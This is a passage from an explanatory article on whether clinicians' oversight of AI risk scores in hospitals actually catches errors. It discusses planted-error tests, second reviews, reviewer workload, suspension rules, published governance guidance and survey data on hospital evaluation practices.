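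The same result is even less informative about differences between groups. If doctors caught 18 of 25 errors and pharmacists caught 12 of 25, the doctors' rate would be 24 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 points lower to 50 points higher.

The catch rate means little without two comparisons. A clinician who rejected 60% of all scores at random would also catch about 30 of the 50 wrong ones, so the test must include correct scores and count how many she rejects. Some clinicians should also see the same cases without any score. If they get 45 of the 50 right, the wrong scores are causing many of the errors. If they get only 31 right, most of the errors are due to the difficulty of the cases.

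The result also depends on which errors the hospital plants, since only some are visible in the chart, and on how often it plants them, since people look harder when they expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test in which half the scores are wrong will therefore probably make clinicians look more watchful than they are on the ward. An error rate of 5% might be more realistic, but a test with 50 planted errors would then need 1,000 cases.

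Airport security is a precedent for testing people during their real work. Software in many X-ray machines occasionally adds a fake gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The machine afterwards displays a message that the threat was fake, and managers can see how many each screener caught.

Planting false risk scores in live care could harm patients in a way that planting fake bombs in baggage screening does not. A screener who misses a fake bomb has let an ordinary bag through, but a pharmacist who accepts a false high score may refuse a patient medicine, and a nurse who accepts a false low one may leave sepsis untreated. In the example, clinicians would have missed 20 of the 50 errors, each involving a real patient. The software could reveal the error before the decision took effect, but the clinician might already have told the patient or remain anchored on the false number. Staff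 who knew about the tests might also dismiss a real alarming score as another fake.

Hospitals can instead learn from accidental errors. When a laboratory corrects a result that was used to calculate a score, the hospital can review what clinicians did before the correction. These cases are real, but there will be few of them, and they will include only the errors that somebody found.

### Second reviews, reasons and time

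An adverse decision deserves a second review because the patient loses something if it is wrong. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of wrongful refusals. A second reviewer who catches 60% of the rest raises the total to 84%, but the total stays at 60% if the second reviewer sees the score and the first decision and agrees with both. Health Education England points to breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram separately and a defined process settles disagreements. A hospital could similarly hide the score and the first decision from its second reviewer.

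The patient should also get a reason that would justify the decision without the score, so that she has something specific to dispute on appeal. Since few patients appeal, the institution should review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

These controls don't work if reviewers are too busy. An insurance doctor who must finish 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can properly review at most 48, and the software's recommendation is likely to stand for the other 72. As noted earlier, computer records would show a review that lasted only seconds, but a long recorded time is little evidence of a careful review, because the doctor may have been away from her desk.

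Hospitals also have little extra time. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the usual model of oversight rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians with little time or attention to spare can also detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter also consider human vigilance unreliable and suggest designing systems to support it.

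### Switching the score off

A hospital should decide in advance when to suspend a risk score, who can suspend it, and how staff will work without it. Otherwise people tend to explain away each month of poor performance. Some triggers are simple, such as a broken data feed or a vendor update that nobody has tested locally.

A trigger based on accuracy has to allow for chance. If a score produces 100 flags a month and 20% are normally correct, chance alone will take the figure below 15% about once a year. The hospital could require two such months in a row before switching the score off, or investigate after the first. An apparent fall in accuracy might also mean that clinicians are acting on the flags and preventing the predicted events.

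### What the published guidance asks for

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with CHAI in September 2025. It recommends a governance structure, local testing for accuracy and bias, regular monitoring, training, and confidential reporting of safety problems. It also recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. The table compares this guidance with AMIA's proposed positions and CHAI's 2026 overview of its more detailed playbooks.

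| Step | AMIA | Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | CHAI's 2026 overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| List permitted and forbidden uses | Someone must approve what is used where | General policies on use | Yes |
| Validate locally | Clinical validation, not specifically local | Yes | Yes |
| Run silently first | No | No | Yes |
| Set the threshold by the cost of errors | No | No | No |
| Record judgments before and after the score | No | No | No |
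| Track overrides | Considers whether clinicians accept, modify or override | No | Lists clinician override as a topic |
| Test reliance with hidden or planted scores | No | No | No |
| Second review of adverse decisions | No | No | No |
| Give the patient a reason | No | Notice that AI affects care, when appropriate | Patient transparency in general |
| Protect reviewers' time | Wants research on mental burden | No | Staffing in general |
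| Set a rule for switching off | No | No | Yes |

Most of this guidance covers whether the model works, with much less on whether clinicians notice when it fails. AMIA comes closest to addressing that in principle, because it treats human oversight as four "loops" covering design, clinical use, governance and learning after launch. But it doesn't set out how to measure whether any of them works.

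The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to measuring oversight in its *Checklist on Human Intervention of ADM* (2026). The checklist applies to automated decision-making in general and recommends more formal oversight where the risk to people is higher. The law firm DLA Piper says the checklist covers whether an organisation has logs, performance indicators, a way to appeal, investigations after failures, and staff with authority to override or suspend the system. Clear standards for "effective" oversight are still hard to define, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

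Clinicians could help with monitoring because they know why they override a score. But none of the 32 frameworks reviewed in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) suggested involving healthcare practitioners in monitoring after launch.

The Joint Commission now offers a voluntary certificate based on this work. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a health network in July. The certificate covers an organisation's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that it does not validate individual AI products. A patient therefore can't infer from a hospital's certificate that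 its clinicians catch a particular score's mistakes.

### What hospitals do

The best evidence on US practice comes from a national survey that Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024:

| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
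|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year. But about four in ten did not report monitoring most of their models after launch, when staff begin to rely on them.

These figures may make hospitals look better than they are. Only 51% responded, and although the researchers adjusted for differences in size and type, hospitals that take AI governance seriously may have been more likely to respond. Respondents were typically chief information officers, and one in five didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. Hospitals could also have counted anything from a silent run to a quick look at the vendor's dashboard as "evaluation".

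Three quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more problems, or each may assume that another is checking. Two thirds of hospitals had a dedicated committee or task force. CHAI puts the share of health systems with formal AI governance frameworks lower, at under 30%, perhaps because it counts only more developed arrangements.

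The survey's published results cover the models and who evaluates them, so they don't show how many hospitals track overrides or test whether clinicians catch errors. A hospital could answer yes to every question about evaluation without knowing whether its "not the sole basis" statement is true.

### Would these controls slow care?

One objection to these controls is that they take time and money, so patients would wait longer and hospitals would give up useful scores. A second review of 200 refusals a month, at 15 minutes each, takes 50 hours of a clinician's time. Healthcare Dive also notes how much labour hospitals need to govern and monitor AI tools. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues point out that an emergency department that waits too long to introduce a better triage score is left with its existing inefficiencies.

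This is a good argument against applying every control to every score, but a much weaker one against applying them where a mistake takes something away from a patient. A sepsis alert shouldn't wait for a second reviewer, but a decision to stop someone's long-term pain medicine usually can. Hidden-score comparisons and simulated errors need only a sample of cases or a few weeks. They might also save time, because a hospital that finds a score doesn't improve decisions can stop showing it.

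The objection is most persuasive for small hospitals. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems, and expensive controls could widen that gap. Small hospitals could pool their data or share a testing service, which CHAI suggests exploring. Pooled results would be less reliable for any one hospital, given how much the Epic sepsis model's performance varied from place to place.

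Price's more radical long-term answer is to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work safely without constant supervision by clinicians. Doing so would at least acknowledge how little some reviews achieve, but it would require much stronger evidence about the software than most overdose scores have. Until that evidence exists, a hospital that can't afford to test its reviewers can at least exclude the score from decisions to refuse care.
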